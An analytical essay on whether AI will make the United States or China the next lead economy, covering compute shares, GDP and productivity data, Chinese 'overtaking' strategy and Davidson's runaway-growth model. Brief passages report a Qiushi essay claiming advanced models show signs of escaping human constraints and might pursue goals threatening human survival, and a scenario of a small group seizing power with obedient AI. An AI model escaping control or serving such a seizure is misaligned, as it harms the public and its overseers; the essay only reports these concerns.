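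Revenue is at least as concentrated as compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's biggest, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest built or under construction.

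The exception is manufacturing. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. This is unusual for a lead economy, because Britain spun its own cotton and the United States built its own cars. China is not about to take over either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supply.

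Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In the long-cycle account, a leader turns the profits of its new industry into military power, but a government cannot assume that private firms will cooperate. According to Segal, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran.

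### Is AI speeding up the American economy?

A new industry can raise national output in two ways. Building it creates work for suppliers, and using it makes other businesses more productive.

According to the Council of Economic Advisers, AI investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported in August that AI could account for about a third of American growth.

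Estimates like these can mislead if they leave out imports. When an American company spends $100 on servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the net effect is zero. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly employs people in the United States. But the equipment stimulates domestic industry much less than railways did in nineteenth-century Britain, where British firms made the rails and locomotives.

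The U.S. economy is doing well overall. Axios (November 2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the government's upward revision of its growth estimate to consumer spending and the AI build-out. Rainey reported from the earlier estimate that house-building fell at a 3.3 percent rate as data centres crowded it out, so some AI investment has replaced other investment.

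Using AI should eventually matter more than building it, and the effects of that use should show up in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, found that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is faster growth than in the two decades before 1995 but slower than in the decade after. It was at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity growth has not sped up as AI has spread.

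This is weak evidence against AI being the next leading sector, because new technologies usually raise productivity late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth picked up about eight years later. The Council of Economic Advisers also notes that much of the growth of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. It prefers to track investment, model performance and the revenue of AI companies, which can show that the AI industry is growing but not that it is raising growth in the rest of the economy.

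### The White House's second "Great Divergence"

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the gap that opened when industrial countries began to grow much faster than other countries. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause another one, with the United States in front. According to CADE Project's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*, the council's answer is probably yes, if investment and policy continue as they are. The president's annual economic report repeated the comparison in April, in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

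The paper collects forecasts of how much AI will raise GDP. They range from about 1 percent, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, to as much as 45 percent, from Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements. Forecasts from the consultancy Oxford Economics and the bank Goldman Sachs fall in between. The table's last column converts each total into an average yearly gain.

| Forecast | Total effect on GDP | Period | Extra growth per year |
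|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (United States) | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Oxford Economics (United States) | 1.8–4% | 8 years | 0.2–0.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs (world) | 7% | 10 years | 0.7 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (United States) | 20–45% | 10 years | 1.8–3.8 points |

Productivity growth regularly varies by half a percentage point or more from year to year, so today's figures could not distinguish the first three forecasts even if AI were already having its full effect. The gains in the last forecast are not visible yet, as they would be if they were arriving evenly, but they could still come later.

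The Council argues that the 1.3 percent from AI investment seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. This doesn't follow, because the forecasts are about what AI will add once businesses use it, and spending on data centres would raise GDP for a while even if nobody found a use for them. The paper also compares the 1.3 percent with American railway investment, which peaked at 2.6 percent of GDP in 1854, but the railway figure is a share of GDP and the 1.3 percent is a growth rate.

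The paper's evidence on economic growth is even weaker. It reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against 1.1 percent for the G7 countries. The partnership did not exist until December 2025, so it cannot have caused the difference.

The paper is stronger on how a divergence might happen. It cites Alonso and colleagues, who estimate a long-run American gain that ranges from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, depending on which workers AI replaces. If AI mostly replaces unskilled workers, poor countries lose the advantage of cheap labour and rich countries get further ahead. If it mostly replaces skilled workers, the gap widens less.

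Neither outcome would determine which of the rich and powerful countries leads. The first Great Divergence put Britain far ahead of India and China but did not stop the United States from overtaking it. A second divergence could leave both the United States and China far ahead of everyone else.

### Who has the energy?

AI data centres run on ordinary electricity, so AI has not brought a new fuel comparable to coal or oil. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts their combined demand at tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses.

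China can supply that much power much more easily than the United States can. In 2024 it generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than twice the American total, and added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time, but the difference is still very large. In the United States, a new data centre may have to wait years for permits and a connection to the grid. Some developers avoid the wait by burning natural gas on site, as xAI did at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis.

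Cheap power matters less for AI than it did for cars, though, because chips cost so much more than electricity. If a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion to build and equip and lasts five years, that comes to $8 billion a year. Running it continuously takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which cost about $0.6 billion at $70 each. Electricity is then about 7 percent of the total cost, and halving its price would save less than 4 percent. The American problem is therefore getting power quickly rather than cheaply. China has plenty of power but too few good chips, and it can partly compensate by running more of its weaker chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

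By Thompson's energy test, the United States does not look like the next lead economy, because it leads in AI while China leads in making solar panels and batteries. Industrial Britain and later the United States each led in both the new industries and the new energy sources of their time, so there is no good precedent for a split. The split may not matter, though, if new fuels were essential only in the age of coal and oil.

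### Which account of AI fits best?

AI's growth and its concentration in one country fit the classic leading-sector account well. That country is far ahead, its firms take most of the revenue, and its share is still rising, as one would expect before rivals catch up. The account fits manufacturing and the wider economy less well, because the growth it predicts there has not appeared.

A second view is that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the countries that use it best will gain the most. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people and organizations will change more slowly than AI improves, and that this will limit how quickly AI's effects are felt. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety, so patients will benefit sooner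 only if drug testing also gets faster. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that AI agents had written.

This view explains why an industry can grow so fast while productivity doesn't, and why countries with little hope of building the best models still expect to benefit from AI. Segal writes that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. Kahl thinks leadership may divide, with American firms ahead in advanced models and Chinese firms ahead in selling cheaper models worldwide and putting AI into machines and factories. Industrial leadership was similarly divided before 1914, when Germany dominated dyes and the United States dominated cars.

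The weak point is the assumption that organizations will always adapt slowly. Businesses have increased their spending on Anthropic's models much faster than factories adopted electric motors. Some of that spending may be experimental, and much of it is for writing software, where results are easy to check. But AI could also do some of the work of adapting organizations to use it.

If AI could do all the work that people do, neither account would apply. Normally, when a country adds machines without adding workers, each new machine adds less output than the last. That limit would disappear if the machines could also do the workers' jobs. Suppose that $100 of machines produces $60 of goods a year, and that the owners spend $15 of this on replacing worn-out machines and $45 on additional ones. The stock of machines and its output would then grow by 45 percent a year, doubling in less than two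 years. The economist Robin Hanson reached a growth rate of that size in a 2001 paper. The Council of Economic Advisers cites the paper but leaves this case out of its own analysis, so its forecast of a divergence doesn't depend on it.

If AI could learn and adapt a leading country's methods, the workers and engineers who do this now would matter less. A country's position would depend on how much compute it has and how fast it can add more. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one and argues that better AI turns more compute into more workers and faster research. On those figures, the United States would start far ahead. But the country that could build chips, power stations and robots fastest would gain ground every year, and that might eventually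 be China, which makes a third of the world's goods.

It is hard to judge how close AI is to this point. The Council wrote in January that AI agents could not fully replace even a remote assistant, but it relied on a study from March 2025, and models have become far more capable since. Kapoor and colleagues' rejected papers are more recent evidence that AI cannot yet do every kind of work.

Finally, AI might be a large and profitable industry that does little for growth in the rest of the economy. If Acemoglu is right, AI will raise American GDP by less than 2 percent in ten years and won't be a leading sector in Thompson's sense, however much companies spend on chips. The productivity figures are consistent with this so far. But he made that forecast in 2024, when AI could do much less, and people who dismissed computers in 1987 on the same kind of evidence were wrong. The general-purpose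 view fits the present figures best.

### What belongs to the sector?

The American share of AI depends heavily on which activities count. A rough version of Reuveny and Thompson's leading-sector share could average the American shares of compute (72 percent) and notable models (69 percent), which gives about 71 percent.

Adding chip manufacturing, where the American share is 3 percent, lowers the average to 48 percent, which is no longer a majority. But Reuveny and Thompson counted only the output of major powers, which would exclude Taiwan and South Korea. The United States makes about 3 percent of the most advanced AI chips and China about 1 percent, so the American share of their combined output is 75 percent, which raises the average to 72 percent. The United States therefore looks dominant or middling depending on whether the calculation includes Taiwan, which makes nearly all of these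 chips.

The AI sector could also be defined more broadly. If AI belongs to the information industries, as Perez thinks, its growth extends a sector that Americans already led. If the sector includes the robots, vehicles and factory machines that run on AI, China's share would be much larger than its 10 percent of compute. Measuring that share would require deciding which machines count as AI products, which will get harder as more machines contain AI.

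## Why does China see AI as a chance to overtake?

Chinese leaders describe the past two centuries as a series of technological revolutions that China missed. In this account, Britain and then the United States led the world because they led those revolutions, and China suffered invasion because it took no part in them. If AI is the next revolution, China could fall further behind or use the upheaval to pass the United States. Some Chinese economists think, based on history, that overtaking is possible, and the government has been planning for it since 2017.

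### The story of the missed revolutions

Xi Jinping often speaks of a "new round" of technological revolution. The Center for Strategic Translation's *new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation* traces the phrase to a 2013 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group. It explains that Chinese leaders know the last two hegemons led the last three technological revolutions, and that they often blame their own country's eclipse on its failure to industrialize. Chinese schoolchildren learn this lesson as the saying "the backward will be beaten".

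The saying refers to a series of defeats. Britain won the First Opium War of 1839–42, took Hong Kong and forced China to open its ports. Other powers followed, and in 1895 Japan took Taiwan. The Party calls the years from the Opium War to its own victory in 1949 the "century of humiliation".

Xi applied the lesson to the present in a 2018 speech, telling Chinese scientists that a historic opportunity had arrived but "we can also miss it", according to Ma (2019), in *Xi's remarks on the key role of science and technology*. The official English text of the speech, *Make China a Global Center for Science and Innovation* (2021), lists AI first among new information technologies. In January 2026, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026).

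Xi is more diplomatic with foreigners. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to an international conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) cited the steam engine, electricity and the Internet before calling AI a "rare, historic opportunity" for all countries. He did not mention humiliation or overtaking anyone.

### Did China miss the Industrial Revolution?

Historians agree that China fell far behind. Its share of world manufacturing dropped from about 33 percent in 1800 to about 6 percent in 1900, by Bairoch's estimates, but historians disagree about why. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China, the lower Yangzi valley, was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. He argued that England then pulled ahead largely because it had conveniently located coal and could draw on land in the Americas.

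China's rulers also tried to catch up. From the 1860s, Qing dynasty officials built arsenals, shipyards, coal mines and a steamship company in what historians call the Self-Strengthening Movement. The Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai, founded in 1865, made guns and ships and translated Western scientific books. Older histories blamed the movement's failure on Confucian conservatism or on officials who interfered in business. The historian Benjamin Elman argues that it looked like a failure mainly in hindsight, after Japan destroyed China's modern northern fleet in 1894–95.

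A lack of money was a large part of the problem. The Qing state taxed lightly, and it had just fought the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed at least 20 million people. Treaties with foreign powers limited its import tariffs to about 5 percent. After the war of 1894–95 it owed Japan 230 million taels of silver, more than twice its yearly revenue. China had lost partly because it was backward, and the defeat left it with less money to modernize.

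New technology alone would not have made China an industrial power. In 1895 British-ruled India had about 30,000 kilometres of railway and China had only a few hundred, yet India did not become an industrial power either. China's own government was also to blame for some missed chances. China made its first integrated circuit in 1965, only seven years after the Americans, but lost much of the following decade to the Cultural Revolution, when Mao Zedong's government closed universities and sent scientists to work on farms. The official story is right about how harmful it is to fall behind, but it wrongly suggests that China failed to spot the right technology, when the Qing had spotted it and lacked the revenue and peace to build on it.

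### Two theories about when leadership moves

Chinese long-wave theorists have tried to work out when a country can overtake. *The Periodization and Analytical Framework of Economic Long Waves* (Hu, Liu and Gao, 2023) combines Marx's ideas with Perez's. It counts three industrial revolutions since the 1760s, each with two long waves. Each revolution has four stages, much like Perez's: introduction, expansion, coordination and maturation. The introduction and coordination stages are slumps.

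Like Perez, Hu and colleagues place AI within the information revolution. They put it in the second half and date its arrival to 2011, when IBM's Watson computer beat human quiz champions. The world has been in the coordination stage since the financial crisis of 2008, and the upswing should begin in the 2030s. They argue that less-developed countries have a window of opportunity in both slumps, so China's window is open now. Their example is the United States, which overtook Britain during the introduction of the second industrial revolution.

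The example does not support the claim about the present, because it comes from an introduction stage, while China's chance is supposed to come in a coordination stage. Hu and colleagues date two earlier coordination stages, to 1825–1848 and 1913–1945. Britain stayed in front through the first, and the United States, already the leading industrial economy, extended its lead in the second. Hu and colleagues also write that research on long waves in China must provide theoretical support for building socialism, so their theory is partly an argument for a policy. They also put a question mark on their dates for the next upswing.

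The other theory concerns science. The British physicist J. D. Bernal described in *Science in History* (1954) how the centre of scientific work had moved from country to country. In 1962 the Japanese historian Mitsutomo Yuasa measured these moves by counting entries in a chronology of scientific achievements. He defined a country as the world's scientific centre while it produced more than a quarter of them.

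| Centre | Years | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1540–1610 | 70 years |
| England | 1660–1730 | 70 years |
| France | 1770–1830 | 60 years |
| Germany | 1810–1920 | 110 years |
| United States | 1920– | 106 years so far |

The four completed terms average 78 years, which is why people often say the centre moves about every 80 years. Yuasa expected the American term to end around 2000. The idea has been very influential in China. Xi listed the same five countries in a 2021 speech on attracting talent, and DigiChina, a Stanford University project, titled its translation of the 2018 speech *Strive to Become the World’s Primary Center for Science* (2021).

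Four cases that range from 60 to 110 years cannot establish a rule. The count also depends on what was judged important enough to include in the chronology. By a different measure, the centre may already have moved to China. A Japanese government institute found that China produced 27 percent of the world's most-cited 1 percent of papers in 2018–2020, and the United States 25 percent. But Chinese researchers often cite one another, and American scientists still win far more Nobel Prizes. In 2024 Xi himself considered China still weak in original innovation and talent, according to the introduction to Xi (2024), *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*.

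### Overtaking by changing lanes

Chinese officials and businesspeople call the strategy that follows from these theories "overtaking by changing lanes" (*huandao chaoche*). The phrase grew out of an older one, "overtaking on the bend", which meant gaining on a rival while it slowed down, for instance during a financial crisis. Changing lanes means moving to a different technology, where the leader's long experience is worth less. Li Donghong of Tsinghua University, quoted by Chinascope, similarly argues that a technological revolution often changes the path of industry, so countries that are behind on the old path can catch up.

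Electric cars are the usual example. Chinese carmakers spent decades in joint ventures with foreign firms and still could not match their engines and gearboxes, which electric cars do not need. Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer who became China's science minister in 2007, persuaded the government to bet on batteries, and by 2024 about half of the new cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrids. Switching technology was not enough by itself. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that the government gave the electric car industry over $230 billion in support between 2009 and 2023. China also already had a large battery industry that supplied makers of phones and laptops.

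Mobile payment is the other favourite example of overtaking. Few Chinese people had credit cards in the 2000s, and few shops had card terminals. Alipay and WeChat Pay let street vendors take payment with a printed QR code, so most people went straight from cash to phones. Card companies in rich countries had less reason to replace a system that worked. China led in using the technology, although the QR code was invented in Japan in the 1990s. But its lead has stayed mostly at home, and Visa and Mastercard still dominate card payments between countries.

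### Does Beijing want AGI or wide use?

The government's 2017 *New Generation AI Development Plan* called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2023 Xi introduced the term "new quality productive forces", Marxist vocabulary for growth that comes from technology, with AI as the leading example, rather than from adding workers and capital.

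In August 2025 the "AI Plus" initiative turned these ideas into targets for AI agents and smart devices, which are meant to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Such targets can be easy to meet on paper, because a phone with a built-in assistant might count. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a US House committee that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 adds robots and other machines that run on AI, and calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls.

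Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology that should improve factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and that they are not trying to achieve AGI. This is close to Ding's theory that the country that uses a technology most widely gains the most. In *China's AI Rise* (2026), a collection from the Center for a New American Security, the researcher Ruby Scanlon likewise describes a government "pushing this diffusion agenda".

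Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the LessWrong essay *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). It is also hard to tell whether Beijing prefers wide use of AI or has had to settle for it, though Chan thinks both are true. China has a tenth of the world's computing power, so it has good reason to say that computing power will not decide the race.

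### The warning in *Qiushi*

The government's aim of spreading AI everywhere assumes that people will stay in control of it. Xi raised the risk of "loss of control" in the Shanghai speech. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. In September, China was still dismissing American talk of human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The column described Beijing as more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart.

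Two months later the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed a much starker warning. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The Carnegie Endowment's Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. But the editors repeated the passage eleven days later in a digest, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it was probably deliberate.

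Qing Yuan's essay recommends more research on safety tools, early-warning systems, and cooperation that begins with uncontroversial subjects such as weather forecasting and disaster relief. It also blames unnamed countries for imposing rounds of export controls and destroying the trust that cooperation needs. It does not propose slowing down. A government that thinks it is catching up has little reason to accept a pause that would freeze the present ranking. After meeting Xi that same week, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short record of the meeting gave few details.

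### Do Chinese strategists think America is declining?

Trying to overtake the United States through AI is more tempting if China believes American power is declining. For years official sources avoided saying that it was. *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, published in China Leadership Monitor, found no open claim of decline in authoritative texts, one of which insisted that China's rise did not mean America's decline. A later article in the same journal found a sharp rise in Chinese newspapers' use of phrases such as "the East is rising and the West is declining". It attributed this to growing confidence at home and to Trump's return to power.

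Wu Xinbo (2026), a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues more cautiously in *American Power* that American growth is losing momentum. The country's share of world output passed 30 percent after the Cold War but fell below 25 percent in 2008. Its infrastructure is ageing, its manufacturing is less competitive, and federal debt and the use of the dollar as a weapon are making investors wary.

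Wu accepts that the United States leads in AI and can expect to benefit greatly from it. But Wu, like many Western observers, notes that the productivity gains have not appeared and that data centres are short of electricity. Wu adds that some Chinese scholars think the AI bubble will very likely burst before a mature AI economy arrives.

Wu's case has a weak starting point. The American share of world output at market exchange rates was about 26 percent in 2024, below its peak around 2000 but above its level in 2008. Chinese observers who expected the financial crisis to end American leadership were too early, much like the Americans who predicted its end in the 1980s. Wu is more convincing in arguing that the United States invents things and then struggles to manufacture them, as happened with batteries and solar panels.

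### Where a late start helps and where chips hold China back

In the leapfrogging model, a follower overtakes because the leader's firms decline to adopt the new technology. American firms, however, are adopting AI. Chan noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. The model also requires old skills to be of little use with the new technology. That was roughly true in the shift from engines to electric cars, but AI runs on chips, and chipmaking depends on decades of accumulated experience more than almost any other industry, so China still needs those older skills.

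The main obstacle is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and the only company that sells the machines, ASML in the Netherlands, cannot sell them to China. Chinese factories therefore use older machines that print coarser patterns, and build up each fine layer in several passes. Each pass can introduce defects. For a hypothetical chip with ten fine layers, where each pass succeeds on 99 percent of chips, 90 percent of chips would work with one pass per layer but only 67 percent with four. Four passes would also require four times as much printing for those layers.

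Being late has still helped Chinese developers. They could study what others had published, and scarcity pushed them to economize. One way to economize is to build a very large model but use only a small part of it for each word. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, less than 4 percent. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), reports that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, and that leading Chinese models cost much less than comparable American ones, sometimes less than a tenth as much.

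Some of China's catching up comes from "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, though Chan thinks it explains only part of their progress. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader cheaply, but it does little to help the follower overtake, because it requires a better model to copy. Chan judged in April that Chinese models were several months or more behind. Sebastian Raschka estimated in December, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones.

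China is better placed to overtake in machines that use AI. Robots need motors, sensors and batteries, which Chinese factories already make for cars and phones. The company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American firms have better software for robots and self-driving cars, but Chan doubts that they can match China's scale of production. Zhou says that the limit on AI's growth is shifting from chips to electricity, which would favour China. Chan says that China's immediate problem is still a shortage of factories that can make advanced chips.

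Export controls have made that shortage worse but have given Chinese firms a protected market. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 percent. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by joining hundreds of them into one system. Chan expects the controls to slow China in the near term and perhaps speed up its chip industry in the longer run.

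A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. ASML took about thirteen years to go from its first test machines in 2006 to mass production of chips in 2019. Chinese engineers already know that the method works, so they may be faster, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably still years away.

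## Could AI stop other countries from catching up?

Chinese planners hope AI will help China overtake the United States, but a leader in AI might instead pull so far ahead that no country could overtake it. In the past, followers eventually learned the leader's methods, and Britain's long ban on exporting machinery only delayed them. Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI might break this pattern. He calls the argument speculative and considers only economic growth, not war.

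### How one country could outgrow the rest

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects growth to speed up after AGI, once machines can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then keep spending its output on more machine workers. Some would do research that makes the others more productive, so each round of growth would be faster than the last.

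Davidson describes this kind of growth with a simple equation:

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so an economy twice as big grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

Suppose that k is 0.001 and that two economies start at 30 and 20. At first, the larger one grows at 3 percent a year and the smaller one at 2 percent. After 30 years, the larger economy has reached 30 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 300 and the smaller one 20 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 50.

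| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

If both had grown at a steady 3 percent, they would have reached 73 and 49 after 30 years, and the ratio would still be 1.5.

A few months after year 33, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible. So the equation can only describe a period before shortages of energy, land or materials slow growth. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for a leader to end up with nearly all of the world's output. He finds it plausible that the most advanced technology could double output in weeks.

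The argument depends heavily on the assumption that bigger economies grow faster. That isn't generally true of rich countries today, because small ones can buy from and learn from everyone else. Two of the four objections Davidson discusses, those about trade and imitation, are based on this point.

### Does the argument survive trade?

Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy, so the equation applies to a whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

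Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold if it led in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The figure makes sense if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, which would raise the country's share from 25 percent to 73 percent (200 out of 275). The comparison is still generous. Britain started from a very small share and never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output, while most other countries had hardly begun to industrialize. China, Japan and Europe already have modern industries and could use AI in them.

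A bloc could reach that point more easily, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. But they would have to stay united for years, and any ally could profit by trading with the other side.

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that the United States stops trading after it has passed half of world output. If output then fell to a third of its former level everywhere, the United States would still have more than half, and it would soon make up the loss if growth was very fast. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

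Equal losses seem unlikely, though. Suppose the United States produces 60 and everyone else 40. If American output fell to a third and everyone else's fell only to a half, each side would produce 20 and the United States would lose its majority. American AI companies also depend on chips made in Taiwan, so a sudden break would hit the industry that was supposed to drive American growth.

### Imitation is the hardest objection to answer

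Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology, and Davidson sees the same thing happening in AI. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on a question. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the answers of any model whose developer sells access to it, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

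To keep other countries from catching up, a government would have to block its own companies from making profitable sales. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a lot by using its systems to teach German workers to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If Washington banned such sales, American companies would lose the revenue and Chinese companies might take their customers.

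Davidson therefore concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would do this as things stand, because it would mean shutting out other democracies and making Americans poorer for a time. He thinks it could happen either if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

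Imitation would help other countries more if they had strong AI to do the copying. If human engineers take two years to understand and reproduce a new machine, and the leader replaces its machines every few months, the copy will be out of date before it works. But if the followers have AI nearly as good as the leader's, their copying should speed up along with the leader's inventing. The argument for lock-in is therefore strongest when the leader is far ahead in AI, and weak when several countries have similar models.

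The last objection is that a winning bloc would set a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the rest. Imagine that 100 people each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson doesn't think this problem would stop a single country, because its government could prevent regions from breaking away, and he thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together. Allies of the United States might be less confident, because on Davidson's figures the United States already produces close to half of the bloc's output and could outgrow the other members.

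### Could a leader make its advantage permanent?

A country that outgrew everyone else would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. Davidson thinks a leader could avoid this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the energy and materials in the solar system, other countries could later copy its technology but would have much less to use it on.

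It is unclear whether a country with, for example, 60 percent of world output could take nearly everything. If each country got space resources in proportion to its economy, existing shares would stay the same. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, though a dominant state might ignore it. All of this is also a long way off, because output would have to double about thirty times to grow a billionfold.

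Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on advanced AI starts with $1 trillion of machines and factories, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. If its machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, but he later came to think a faster pace was more plausible. He thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, partly because its own government would have strong reasons to step in.

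### Why a short lag matters more when growth is fast

A country could pull ahead by starting earlier, even without a bigger economy. Suppose a follower does exactly what the leader did, but three months later. The leader is then ahead by however much it grows in three months. The table also gives the result for a lag of seven months.

| How fast output grows | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | With a seven-month lag |
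|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 0.7 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Doubles every year | 19 percent | 50 percent |
| Doubles every month | 8 times as large | 128 times as large |

At today's growth rates, a three-month lag would make almost no difference to the size of an economy. If output doubled every month, the same lag would leave the follower with an eighth of the leader's output.

The calculation assumes that the lag stays the same length as growth speeds up. If copying sped up too, the gap might not widen. For example, a follower that was always a quarter of a doubling behind would trail by three months if output doubled yearly and by about a week if it doubled monthly, but the leader's output would be 19 percent higher in both cases.

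The gap would also shrink again when growth slowed. At 3 percent growth, a three-month lag would leave a gap of less than 1 percent. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would have to use its advantage while it lasted, for example by taking scarce resources or disarming its rivals.

### How far behind are the followers now?

The best available evidence comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. This is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

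Raschka estimated that the best Chinese model was about three months behind public closed models. The estimate compares each new open-weight model with the first public closed model to match its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because the measured gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Three earlier flagship models were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out, with no steady trend since 2024. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind.

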